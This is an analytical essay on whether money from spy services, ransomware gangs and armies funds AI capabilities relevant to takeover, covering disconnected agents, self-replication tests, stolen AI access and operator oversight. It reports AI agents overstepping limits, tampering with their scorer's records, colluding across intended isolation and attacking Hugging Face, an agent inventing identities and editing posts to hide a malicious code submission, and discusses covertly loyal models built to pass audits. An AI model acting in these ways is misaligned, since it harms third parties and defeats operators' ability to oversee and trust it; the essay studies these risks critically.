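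Volt Typhoon doesn't fit a simple division between spies who buy concealment and armies that buy reliability, because a presence-based operation needs concealment to be reliable. But it is poor evidence that military money is making AI systems better at hiding. Withers describes human operators who sent commands into the networks to collect passwords and look around, and so had to keep a line of communication open. US agencies found that the group relied largely on stolen accounts and on tools already on the victims' machines.

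That line of communication is a weakness, because defenders can notice the traffic or take over the servers that carry it. Withers expects capable AI systems to reduce the need for it. An army that wanted an operation like Volt Typhoon to be harder to detect would have reason to pay for an agent that could work inside a network for years and rarely contact its operators.

### When the link fails

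Armed forces already pay for machines that keep working when they lose contact with their operators. Jamming in Ukraine often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot in the last few hundred metres, so both sides have added software that recognises a target and steers towards it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. That year, Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

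In most of these systems, the pilot chooses the target and the drone only finishes the attack, but some have more autonomy. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, though Ukraine has an interest in stressing the danger.

These purchases are still consistent with the claim that armies pay for obedience, because a commander can set limits in advance on a drone that can't receive an order to cancel its attack. These limits can include an area, a type of target and a time after which the drone must abandon the attack. The army gives up late cancellation, usually for a minute or less, to make the attack more likely to succeed. A drone also soon runs out of battery. Dubber and Lazar make a similar point about all physical weapons, which need fuel, ammunition and repairs, so a single runaway machine can do only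 limited harm.

Russia and Ukraine also fly large numbers of drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. The cable limits range and can snag, but it keeps the pilot in control until impact. Demand for drones that resist jamming is therefore only partly demand for autonomy. The software in the guidance kits is also narrow. Recognising a tank with a small onboard computer has little to do with planning a long campaign, so the money spent on it probably does little to make an AI takeover possible.

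A cyber agent without a link to its commander is more worrying. Stuxnet had to work inside an Iranian nuclear site with no internet connection, so its makers spent years learning about the equipment and programmed the attack in advance. It could only follow its instructions, although it still spread to computers outside the site. An AI agent could study the equipment after it arrived and change its plan. It would need much less preparation, but its commander would know much less about what it would do. Unlike a drone, it could also keep running for months. Dubber and Lazar stress that such an agent could copy itself to other networks, so that cutting off any one machine would no longer stop it.

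States have so far kept cyber conflict under control partly because people could pause, redirect or abort an operation, according to Just Security. The article summarises Ee and colleagues' report, so it isn't independent support for their views. It recommends that defence and intelligence agencies fund fail-safes and ways of monitoring an agent's integrity, and that high-risk attacks require executive-level approval. A fail-safe for an agent without a communications link could be an expiry date, after which it deletes itself unless it has received a new order. Commanders would have to accept losing some footholds that were still useful.

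Even a simple stop order is difficult in military operations, because the enemy has reason to send fake ones and the agent has to reject them. A digital signature made with a secret key can identify genuine orders, as long as the enemy hasn't stolen the key. But the enemy will also try to disable the agent by other means, such as deleting its files, blocking its traffic or feeding it false instructions, and the army will want it to survive all of these. The same skills would work equally well against its own operators' attempts to shut it down, if it ever stopped accepting their signature.

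## Money, computing and operation without human support

An agent that has lost contact with its commander still needs a machine to run on, and somebody usually pays for that machine. Acquiring money or computing is a separate competency from operating without human support, which means keeping the operation going when no person pays the bills, replaces lost servers or restarts failed agents.

Getting money and keeping servers running are separate competencies, though people often merge them. An agent could hold $1 million in cryptocurrency and still stop running when its server contract lapsed, if it didn't know how to renew the contract. A company's cloud software may restart failed servers all month with nobody watching, but it depends on the company to pay the provider.

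How long an operation runs unattended depends on how often something breaks and how much of it the agent can repair. Let f be the chance per day of a fault that would stop the operation, and r the share of these faults that the agent fixes by itself. The operation then runs for an average of

1 / (f(1 − r))

days before it needs a person. With one such fault every ten days, an agent that fixes 90% of them lasts 100 days, and one that fixes 99% lasts 1,000. Extra money helps only with faults that money can fix. An agent that can't get past an identity check will stop at the first one it has to pass, however rich it is.

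### Self-replication

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the agent's code and the software needed to run them.

Self-replication draws on both competencies, because an agent must obtain a second machine before it can copy itself, and a spare copy lets the operation survive the loss of the first. Suppose defenders shut down each copy with probability d per day, and each copy makes a new one with probability b per day. If b is no larger than d, the copies eventually die out. If b is larger, the chance that a group of n copies dies out is roughly (d/b)^n.

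With d at 10% and b at 20%, a single copy and its descendants have a 50% chance of dying out, but for a group of five the chance is only about 3%. This assumes that defenders find each copy separately. If finding one copy teaches them how to recognise and remove all the others, starting with five offers much less protection.

### What the tests show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the component skills with a benchmark called RepliBench. The abstract of the RepliBench paper describes 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying out model weights, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there for a long time. On 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

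The models were best at obtaining money and computing, though they had trouble with the identity checks that banks and cloud companies require. They were weakest at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. It simulated some of the payment processors and cloud providers, and it doesn't claim that a model that passed every task could replicate from start to finish. A failure is more informative than a pass, because a model that can't complete the individual tasks probably can't replicate.

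Uuk and colleagues likewise found that neither of the two studies they reviewed showed sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles. Air, Volkov and colleagues have since tested several steps of replication together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Their agent had to break into a web application, find the password for the application's server, copy a model and its software to that server, and get the copy to answer requests.

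Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, managed this in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, managed it in 81%. Both copied an open-weight Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. A smaller Qwen model, which needs only one data-centre processor, copied itself in 33% of runs. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82.

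Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in every run and copied the weights across in 86% of runs, but produced a working copy in only 16%. Opus 4.6 took control slightly less often but got five times as many copies working. Most of the improvement therefore came from being better at moving, installing and starting software on an unfamiliar machine. Any company that uses AI agents to manage its servers wants that skill, so the skill would probably have improved without money from spies or gangs.

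In a longer test, the small Qwen model copied itself to three more machines, one after another, across three continents. It took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. But Air and colleagues had arranged for the agent to find each machine, and each had a single easy flaw, no defences and a processor big enough for the model. They think finding suitable machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle. Because they also provided all the machines and ended the test after the third copy, the test provides little evidence about whether the copies could have kept themselves running for a month.

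### Stolen access to AI

Many criminals who work for profit stole computing during 2026. In an attack that security companies call LLMjacking, an intruder takes over a company's cloud account and uses or resells the AI services that the company pays for. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant responded to several such cases in 2026. In some of them, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and in the worst they reached $1 million. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes similar cases in which attackers found exposed credentials and were using them in a resale service within minutes, which led to nearly $1 million in charges.

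The underground shops that resell this access charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure use. A victim's bill doesn't reliably show how much the thief earns. If a model normally costs $10 per million tokens and the thief resells it for $1, the thief earns $100,000 from use that costs the victim $1 million. Prices vary too widely to show a typical discount, because the shops sell both leading models and models with their safety restrictions removed.

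Demand for stolen AI accounts seems to be growing. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that their average price more than doubled during the year. Programs that steal passwords now also search the settings files of coding assistants for access keys. Business Standard (2026), drawing on CrowdStrike's research, reports that AI access is easy to turn into money because the thief doesn't have to find valuable data and then sell it. In one case from May 2026, an attacker made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

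Stolen access to a commercial model makes an operation cheaper but leaves it dependent on the provider, which runs the model and can cancel the key. One botnet (a network of hijacked computers) made millions of requests with leaked credentials but lost access after about 24 hours. A stolen processor makes the thief more independent because it can run an open-weight model. Mitchell describes an intruder who entered a company's cloud systems with an exposed access token, started servers there and asked for a larger quota of graphics processors. The Romanian news site DCNews reports that a similar case, perhaps the same one, happened in April 2026.

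Mitchell reports that attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation, then threatened to publish them unless it paid. The attackers obtained the model's weights, which is one of the steps in self-replication, but apparently valued the model only for the ransom.

### A spy's own model

Espionage services can usually afford to rent computers, but using hacked ones can help them hide their use of AI. UNC6508, an espionage group that attacked several American hospitals, installed an AI model on machines it had broken into. John Hultquist of Google told DCNews that this let the group avoid monitoring by commercial AI providers.

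In the earlier example, an AI provider with a 5% daily chance of discovering the spy cut the expected stay from 200 days to about 18. Using a local model removes that 5% chance, but its files take up disk space and running it keeps processors busy, which makes the target more likely to discover the spy. If the target's daily chance of discovery rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, the spy lasts about 67 days. A local model is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 5 percentage points to the target's chance.

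UNC6508 shows that some spies want computing that no supplier can watch or switch off. Such computing would also be useful to an AI system that had escaped its developer. But the group replaced only its supplier, and DCNews doesn't suggest that it ran the model without human support. The spies could still reinstall the model whenever they lost a machine.

### North Korea

North Korea hacks for both money and long-term access. In October 2026, thieves took a record sum from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea and put the theft at more than $6 billion. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) gives about $6.3 billion, close to the $6.34 billion Binance set aside to cover it. TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* gives $6.7 billion, which doesn't match the other figures.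 Cryptocurrency companies helped freeze close to $3 billion within a day, leaving the thieves with perhaps $3.3 billion before laundering costs. That is still well above the roughly $2 billion North Korea stole in all of 2025.

The FBI blames the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also holds responsible for stealing $1.5 billion from the Bybit exchange in 2025. TRM Labs and Chainalysis, which trace cryptocurrency, had named the same group within a day of the Binance theft. President Trump said "we don't know if it's North Korea", according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance*, but the report mentions no other suspect. North Korea is very probably responsible. However, the three findings may all rest on the same trail of transactions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent investigations.

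TraderTraitor is part of the Lazarus Group, whose members sometimes have orders to steal money and sometimes to spy. The fake IT workers combine the two goals in one job and earn wages for as long as they stay undetected. At an assumed salary of $120,000 a year, a worker who stays about 176 days, the average estimated earlier from Mandiant's median, would earn about $58,000 before discovery. Matching what the Binance thieves kept would take about 57,000 of these jobs, so the jobs may be worth more for the access they give to companies than for the wages.

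North Korean operatives already use AI for both purposes. Help Net Security reports that the IT workers use language models to write their résumés and sound convincing in interviews. DCNews reports that they have also opened false accounts in bulk to access commercial models. Another suspected North Korean group, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, broke into cryptocurrency organisations and changed the settings of their programmers' copies of Claude Code. The tool then downloaded a backdoor each time a programmer started it, so the backdoor returned even after it was deleted.

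For North Korea, lasting access can be a step towards theft, so the same budget may fund both. But the published accounts give little reason to think that North Korea wants agents that need no staff. The IT worker scheme depends on people to attend interviews and hold jobs, and stolen cryptocurrency is of little use until someone launders it.

### A month's costs

A small example shows which parts of an agent operation can be funded by theft. In it, an operation runs a large open-weight model on one server and keeps two smaller servers as backups, 24 hours a day for 30 days. Air and colleagues give rental prices of $5–8 an hour for the two processors their larger Qwen model needs and $1–2 an hour for the one processor their smaller model needs. The table uses the midpoints of these prices, and its other figures are invented.

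| Item | Monthly cost | Can theft replace the payment? | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main server, $6.50 an hour | $4,680 | Yes, with hijacked processors | Replacing the server when its owner notices |
| Two backups, $1.50 an hour each | $2,160 | Yes, in the same way | The same |
| Ordinary servers that hide the traffic | $300 | Yes, with hijacked machines | Little |
| Accounts that pass identity checks | $400 | Yes, because a stolen account has already passed them | Dealing with any new check |
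| Laundering stolen money to pay the bills | $500 | No, because theft creates this cost | People who receive and pass on the money |
| Repairs and supervision, 20 hours at $50 | $1,000 | No | All of it |
| **Total** | **$9,040** | | |

Renting the three model servers costs $6,840 a month, about three-quarters of the total. A thief who ran up $100,000 of charges in a day would have taken computing worth more than 14 months of that rent. But computing can't be stored for later use, so once the victim closes the account, the operation has to find another.

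Suppose a stolen server lasts three days on average. Keeping three running then takes 30 replacements a month, which adds $1,500 of work if each replacement takes a person one hour. The operation no longer needs rent, verified accounts or laundered money, so its entire cost is now 50 hours of human labour, or $2,500. Using stolen servers cuts the cost by almost three-quarters but more than doubles the upkeep.

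Thieves who steal a lot of computing therefore have reason to automate replacing cancelled keys. The resale services that Unit 42 describes handle tens of millions of requests a day and can add a stolen key within minutes, which would be hard to do by hand. So there is already money in one part of operating without human support. However, ordinary software can easily swap a cancelled key for a fresh one, and people still run the business and deal with its customers.

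An agent may also stop needing human help to pay some costs. A few marketplaces rent out processors for cryptocurrency and ask for little identification, so an agent with stolen cryptocurrency might need neither a verified account nor a launderer. These marketplaces have far fewer processors than the big cloud companies, but the operation in the example needs only three servers.

### Who would pay for an agent that needs nobody

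An agent that did all 50 hours of upkeep itself would save its operator $2,500 a month. Gangs and intelligence agencies already have staff who can do this work, so the saving alone is a weak reason to buy such an agent. They also have a reason to avoid it, because they may lose control of an agent that can keep running without them.

A better argument for delegating upkeep is that fewer traces might lead to a person if an agent set up and replaced its own servers. People who run infrastructure log in from somewhere, pay with something and repeat their habits, and investigators can follow these traces back to them. The open servers that exposed exploit_agent and the Cairn campaign were traces of this kind.

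Let c be the monthly cost of human upkeep, and let e be the amount by which delegation lowers the monthly chance of exposing the operator. Exposure would cost the operator A. Let ℓ be the monthly chance of losing control of the agent, and Z what that loss would cost the operator. Delegation then pays if

c + eA > ℓZ.

If c is $2,500, e is 1% and A is $1 million, the left side is $12,500. If the chance of losing control is also 1% a month, the operator should delegate unless losing control would cost more than $1.25 million.

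Criminals and governments would weigh the risks of exposure and of a runaway agent very differently. A criminal may go to prison if exposed, while most of the damage from a runaway agent would fall on other people. A government often suffers little from exposure because it can deny everything, as China has done over Volt Typhoon, but a runaway agent in a rival's power grid could start a war that the government didn't want. The wish to avoid leaving traces should therefore give criminals a stronger reason than states to want agents that operate without human support, though states have more money to develop them. This reason is weaker while agents remain noisy, because an agent that leaves its own trail may lower the risk of exposure very little, or even raise it.

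Air and colleagues think criminals and state-aligned groups have reasons to release self-replicating agents, for example to keep access to a network while defenders try to clean it. NotPetya shows that some buyers accept a loss of control. But worms like NotPetya are small programs that run on almost any office computer, while the larger Qwen model in the replication tests has about 119 gigabytes of weights and needs two expensive processors, which most victims don't have. Air and colleagues showed that the technique works against easy targets, but they don't report anyone buying or using it.

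An operator can also leave fewer traces while keeping some control. The agent could maintain its own servers but check a public web page for a signed order to stop, or receive only enough cryptocurrency for one month at a time. Such operators would pay for an agent that maintains its servers well and still obeys them. The monthly allowance would be a weak limit if the agent could also steal.

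## Concealment from the agent's own operators

Operators who send an agent into a foreign network learn most of what happened there from the agent. A spy service reads the agent's summary of the stolen files, a ransomware gang reads its list of companies whose systems are locked, and a commander reads its report that a radar is off. If the agent hides things from its operators, they may not find out that they need to stop it.

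An agent may be able to hide from its target or its operator without being inclined to do so. None of the three buyers wants an agent that is willing to hide from its operator, but a buyer who pays for the ability to hide from targets may also get the ability to hide from operators.

Hiding also differs from overstepping, or acting outside one's orders, which an agent can do in plain view. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in people, by misstating or omitting things. It defines scheming as appearing to share the operator's goals while covertly pursuing conflicting ones. A takeover would require the system to keep scheming for as long as people could still stop it.

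### The human double agent

Intelligence services have long had this problem with human double agents, who work for one service while secretly serving another. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, and he passed two polygraph tests in that time. He hid his spying with much the same skills the CIA had taught him for meeting secret sources without foreign governments noticing.

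Ames's case suggests that an officer who can hide his activities from targets can also hide them from his employer. His willingness to betray his employer came from wanting money rather than from his training, since most officers with the same training never betray anyone. Intelligence services still pay for skill at concealment, but they also spend money on preventing betrayal by vetting officers, limiting what each one knows, watching for unexplained wealth and punishing traitors severely.

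An operator can test an AI model thousands of times, which the CIA could not do with Aldrich Ames. But copies of one model share the same faults. If one officer in a thousand turns traitor, a service with a thousand officers should expect about one traitor, while a service running a thousand copies of one model may have none or close to a thousand.

### The transfer argument

The worry that espionage money could produce disloyal agents rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

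1. Espionage pays for agents that go unnoticed by the people and software watching a network.
2. To go unnoticed for long, an agent has to model the watcher. It must predict what the watcher checks, what looks normal and when the watcher has become suspicious.
3. This skill is general, so an agent can use it on anyone who watches, including its operator.
4. Therefore, paying for agents that hide from targets also pays for agents that can hide from operators.

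The conclusion covers only the ability to hide. Espionage payoffs support the claim that spies will pay to stay hidden, at least when there are few targets and the information keeps its value. The claim that hiding requires modeling the watcher is only partly true, because an intruder can also hide on a device that nobody monitors.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that concealment is a general skill. An agent that can stay hidden in a company's network must know about security software and the habits of administrators, but it may still be bad at hiding from its developer, which requires knowledge of training, testing and the monitoring of its own output.

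A second version of the argument is that training could teach an agent to habitually deceive its own overseers. Suppose a developer rewards an agent whenever a monitoring program fails to notice its intrusion. The monitor stands in for the target, but it belongs to the developer. An agent that learns to tamper with the monitor earns the same reward as one that learns to move quietly.

### The Hugging Face break-in

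Events in July 2026 offer a partial test. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model.

OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained deep access to its systems. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They mainly wanted clues about the automated scorer that would grade their work.

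The agents knew they were overstepping. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the break-in was part of its task. Some agents raised ethical doubts in their written reasoning, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Between three and six considered telling a human, but none did.

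The agents also hid things, mostly from the scorer. They believed that it would read their records and disqualify them for cheating, and at least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with those records. METR found false entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 records it examined. The false entries were all small, obvious experiments. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people. The clearest attempts to mislead people targeted Hugging Face, where agents gave malicious files harmless descriptions. A scorer is one way an operator oversees an agent, so tampering with the records is a narrow form of concealment from the operator.

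OpenAI likewise found little sign that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers. It says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but this conflicts with METR's finding of altered entries in the records OpenAI had supplied. METR's claim is better supported, because METR gives a count and describes an example.

METR's finding that the agents seldom hid from people is less certain. Its three investigators had six days and far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. The same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its account was misleading. The inquiry also covered events only up to July 13, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems over the following days.

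The break-in gives the transfer argument mixed support. The agents evaded automated checks at both companies and used hacking skills to falsify their own records, so the technical skills for hiding from a target also helped them hide from their operator. But the agents misjudged how they were being checked. OpenAI's scorer never read the records, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out. They also didn't try to disguise their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full record could have read just as easily.

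OpenAI traces this behaviour, which no spy service paid for, partly to its own training. Models sometimes earned rewards by cheating or by using systems they were not supposed to touch, and both became more common as training went on. A spy service or gang that trained an agent and scored it only on results would risk teaching it the same behaviour.

Operators can lose control of a cyber agent because it pursues a goal they did not give it, because an enemy sabotages or captures it, or because errors spread among agents that influence one another. The July break-in combined misdirected goals with spreading errors. One agent that had taken on a coordinating role sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Others persuaded agents to give up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn something. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool and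 thinks the habit spread to unofficial channels. An army that tested agents one at a time would miss this form of disobedience, because the agents were following orders from other agents instead of their operator.

One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the episode a major warning shot. It is a strong warning about agents overstepping in large numbers but much weaker evidence of scheming, since the agents were trying to pass a test and mostly wrote down what they were doing.

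### The British tests and the Astra models

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem on a smaller scale. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber test in which the institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

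In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

This agent overstepped and hid from outsiders, but AISI describes no attempt to conceal the activity from AISI staff, who found it within hours of noticing unusual network traffic. The case therefore shows an agent deceiving a target without being ordered to, but provides little evidence about whether agents deceive their operators. AISI also can't be certain when the agent understood that the people were real.

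GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in a single run. OpenAI describes them as part of a search for a way into the simulated network, which is overstepping rather than concealment. It adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. This makes the actions less worrying than the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents broke limits they had acknowledged.

AISI's September findings concern GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version with its cyber filters off carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks corrupt software that other people will install, but these took place entirely in simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks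 Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in outside tests Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then went ahead without getting it. The fake identities deceived simulated outsiders, while going ahead without permission was disobedience that the operator could see.

OpenAI shelved the October release of the successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A model can exceed its scope without hiding anything.

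Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, but these incidents are hard to place on it. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, while the signs of level 4 include strategic concealment and measurable harm. The Hugging Face attack began in a controlled test, but it involved falsified records and a real victim.

### What operators can see

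The main objection to the transfer argument is that an operator sees much more than a target does, so an agent that can hide from a target might still be unable to hide from its operator. A company under attack sees some network traffic and a few changed files. The operator can read every command the agent ran and the reasoning it wrote down, and a developer can also examine the model's internal workings.

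The July break-in partly supports this objection, because the agents were explicit about their attempts at deception. OpenAI also ran the reviewing system from its commercial products on some of the July records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The test was preliminary and OpenAI had an interest in the result, but it suggests that the records contained evidence a reviewer could have found.

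Evidence helps only if someone reads it and acts on it. Suppose that 95% of hidden acts leave recognisable evidence, and that the operator reads 20% of the relevant records and acts on half of the evidence found there. The operator then stops about 10% of hidden acts. If the agent leaves evidence half as often, that share falls to about 5%. If the operator instead reads all the records, it rises to about 48%.

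OpenAI detected signs of its agents' activity but had difficulty interpreting and acting on them. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents that were using an internal system as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. By July 5, responders had found that agents had taken over that system. Testing resumed two days later, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20, a week after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

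Operators may also become less able to see what their agents are doing. Redwood Research expects that models able to do more reasoning that people can't read will be more likely to deceive their developers undetected, and considers the risk much lower where the reasoning stays readable. Espionage can reduce oversight even with today's models, because an agent's messages to its operator can reveal it to the target. An agent that reports daily gives its operator 365 chances a year to check on it and gives defenders 365 chances to spot the traffic. If it reports monthly, both numbers fall to 12. A buyer who pays for an agent that avoids detection by communicating less therefore gives up some oversight, even if the agent never learns to deceive anyone.

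### Paying for inspection

A second reason to doubt that espionage money favours disloyal agents is that a buyer who fears betrayal can pay for inspection. Suppose one candidate model in ten would betray its buyer and an inspection catches 80% of those. Out of 100 candidates, the buyer rejects eight, and two of the remaining 92 are disloyal, so the disloyal share falls from 10% to about 2%.

Repeating the same inspection may achieve little, because the two models that passed may pass again for the same reason. Retraining the rejected models until they pass is riskier, since some may become loyal while others only learn what the inspectors look for. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning. A developer that punished suspicious reasoning could just teach a model to stop writing it down.

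Good behaviour under inspection is also weak evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should weigh the results against signs that the model recognises tests. Inspecting people can fail too, as it did when Ames passed his polygraphs. Inspection is still worth paying for because it removes clumsy deceivers and makes it harder for the rest to operate. It weakens the transfer argument most for buyers with the money and skill to do it well, who are far more likely to be large states and AI companies than gangs.

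### Who pays for restraint

Buyers will spend more on restraining an agent if they bear more of the damage when it disobeys. The table shows what it would be worth to halve an agent's chance of seriously overstepping, assuming that chance is 2% in each operation. The losses are invented, except for the army's, which is the cost of an unwanted attack used earlier.

| Buyer | What overstepping costs the buyer | Assumed loss | Worth paying per operation |
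|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware gang | A lost ransom and more police attention | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Espionage service | A lost foothold and exposed tools | $6 million | $60,000 |
| Armed force | An unwanted attack and possible retaliation | $500 million | $5 million |

The gang's figure is low because other people bear most of the damage, for example when its agent shuts down a hospital. Gangs even pay for models with the safety restrictions removed. Armies have the most to lose, so they should pay the most for restraint, unless they care as little about collateral damage as Russia seemed to with NotPetya.

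Being deceived by an agent is a separate loss, and the buyers rank differently on it. A spy service buys information, so an agent that invents findings is worse than useless, because the service may act on them. Claude's false reports in the 2025 espionage campaign were errors, not betrayal, but they would have done a careless reader the same harm. A ransomware gang cares little about the truth in general but a great deal about where the ransom went, since an agent that controls the cryptocurrency could keep it. All three buyers therefore have reason to pay for agents that are honest with them, even if they don't mind what the agents do to others.

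AI companies also pay for restraint, because their customers and regulators hold them responsible. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions before it released Astra. Some restraint costs little. In preliminary tests after the July break-in, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. The models remained as capable as before, and an operator who removes the instructions, or never adds them, gets the original behaviour.

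### Hidden loyalties

One kind of buyer would want an agent to deceive the people who run it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve an institution while advancing the interests of a small group. A faction inside a government could want military systems that pass every official test and then obey the faction during a coup. Such systems would hide their aims from the state, their official operator, while remaining obedient to the faction.

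Copies of a model appeal to plotters because they don't inform on one another unless someone has made them able and willing to. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers and each has a 2% chance of reporting the plot. The chance that nobody reports it is only about 13%. If the plotters replace the officers with copies of a single compromised model, secrecy depends mostly on whether an inspection of that model finds its loyalty to them. If the model has a 50% chance of passing, the plot is almost four times as likely to stay secret.

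Forethought therefore recommends that independent groups audit models, their training data and their training code, and that armed forces buy from several suppliers. If each audit had a 50% chance of catching the plotters, their chance of success would fall from 50% with one supplier to about 13% if they had to compromise three. The protection is much weaker if all three suppliers build on the same model.

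Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most dangerous source of secret loyalties, because they could have one generation of models build the loyalty into the next. Government officials and foreign states could also try to create secret loyalties. A foreign spy service would want its own AI agents to be loyal but would gain from disloyal ones working for its rivals, just as such services have always been willing to pay for double agents.

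Researchers have built experimental models that conceal an aim until a chosen moment, so a secretly loyal system has some technical basis. But Forethought cites no case of a faction or spy service buying one, and it wrote about AI much more capable than what existed in 2025. Secret purchases would be hard to find, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence about how many people have considered one.

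Money spent this way would directly fund a takeover prerequisite, even if skill at one kind of hiding didn't transfer to another. The faction would be paying for a system that hides its intentions while passing its official operator's tests. The faction would also have to check, in secret and with few people, that the system was loyal to the faction. Forethought notes that plotters could fail at this without knowing it, and carry out a successful coup with AI systems that later seized power for themselves.

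## Whether the money changes what AI models can do

Spies, ransomware gangs and armies have money and want several of the skills that an AI takeover needs. For their money to close a gap that AI still has in those skills, a buyer must want the missing skill, try to get it from AI, and spend enough (or narrowly enough) to change a capable model. The improvement must also be one that ordinary customers would not have funded anyway.

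Payoffs and prices leave little doubt that the buyers want some of these skills. The US Army has made the most explicit request for them in AI. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. The Army wants agents that move stealthily, need minimal human oversight, report back as little as possible and delete themselves when they finish, according to *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Help Net Security, 2026). In one scenario shown to vendors, an agent loaded onto a laptop makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC.

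So an army has asked for a single product that conceals itself, copies itself and works without human support. The operators could still set in advance what the agents attack and where, and an agent that deletes itself after one mission is of little use for keeping power. But agents that seldom report to their operators are hard to supervise.

It is much less clear that ECHOTRIBBLE will improve any AI model. The Army wants the agents to be lightweight and to work on networks cut off from the internet, where they can't use a large model hosted elsewhere. An iPad can't run a model with 119 gigabytes of weights, so the copies would need a small model or mostly conventional code. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* describes the programme as in early prototyping, with 65 proposals under assessment in October 2026. Nobody outside the Army knows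 whether the programme has produced a working tool.

### What buyers get from people and equipment

Most of what the three buyers need still comes from somewhere other than AI.

| Buyer | From its own people | From brokers and suppliers | From equipment and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage service | Choosing targets, staying unnoticed, judging stolen files | Exploits, spyware, break-ins done to order | Devices that nobody monitors, relay servers, stolen passwords |
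| Ransomware gang | Attacks, negotiation, laundering | Access to networks, file-locking programs | Hijacked servers and accounts |
| Armed force | Studying the target, deciding to strike | Tools built by contractors | Copies of enemy equipment for testing, footholds prepared in advance |

States spend heavily on hackers. RAND's 2024 report on protecting AI models notes that the Pentagon allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. It also cites an estimate of $400–800 million for North Korea's cyber spending, and a statement by the FBI's director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. These figures are old and rough, and the director was speaking to the congressional committee that sets his agency's budget. But they show that a state that needs stealthy hackers can hire and train them.

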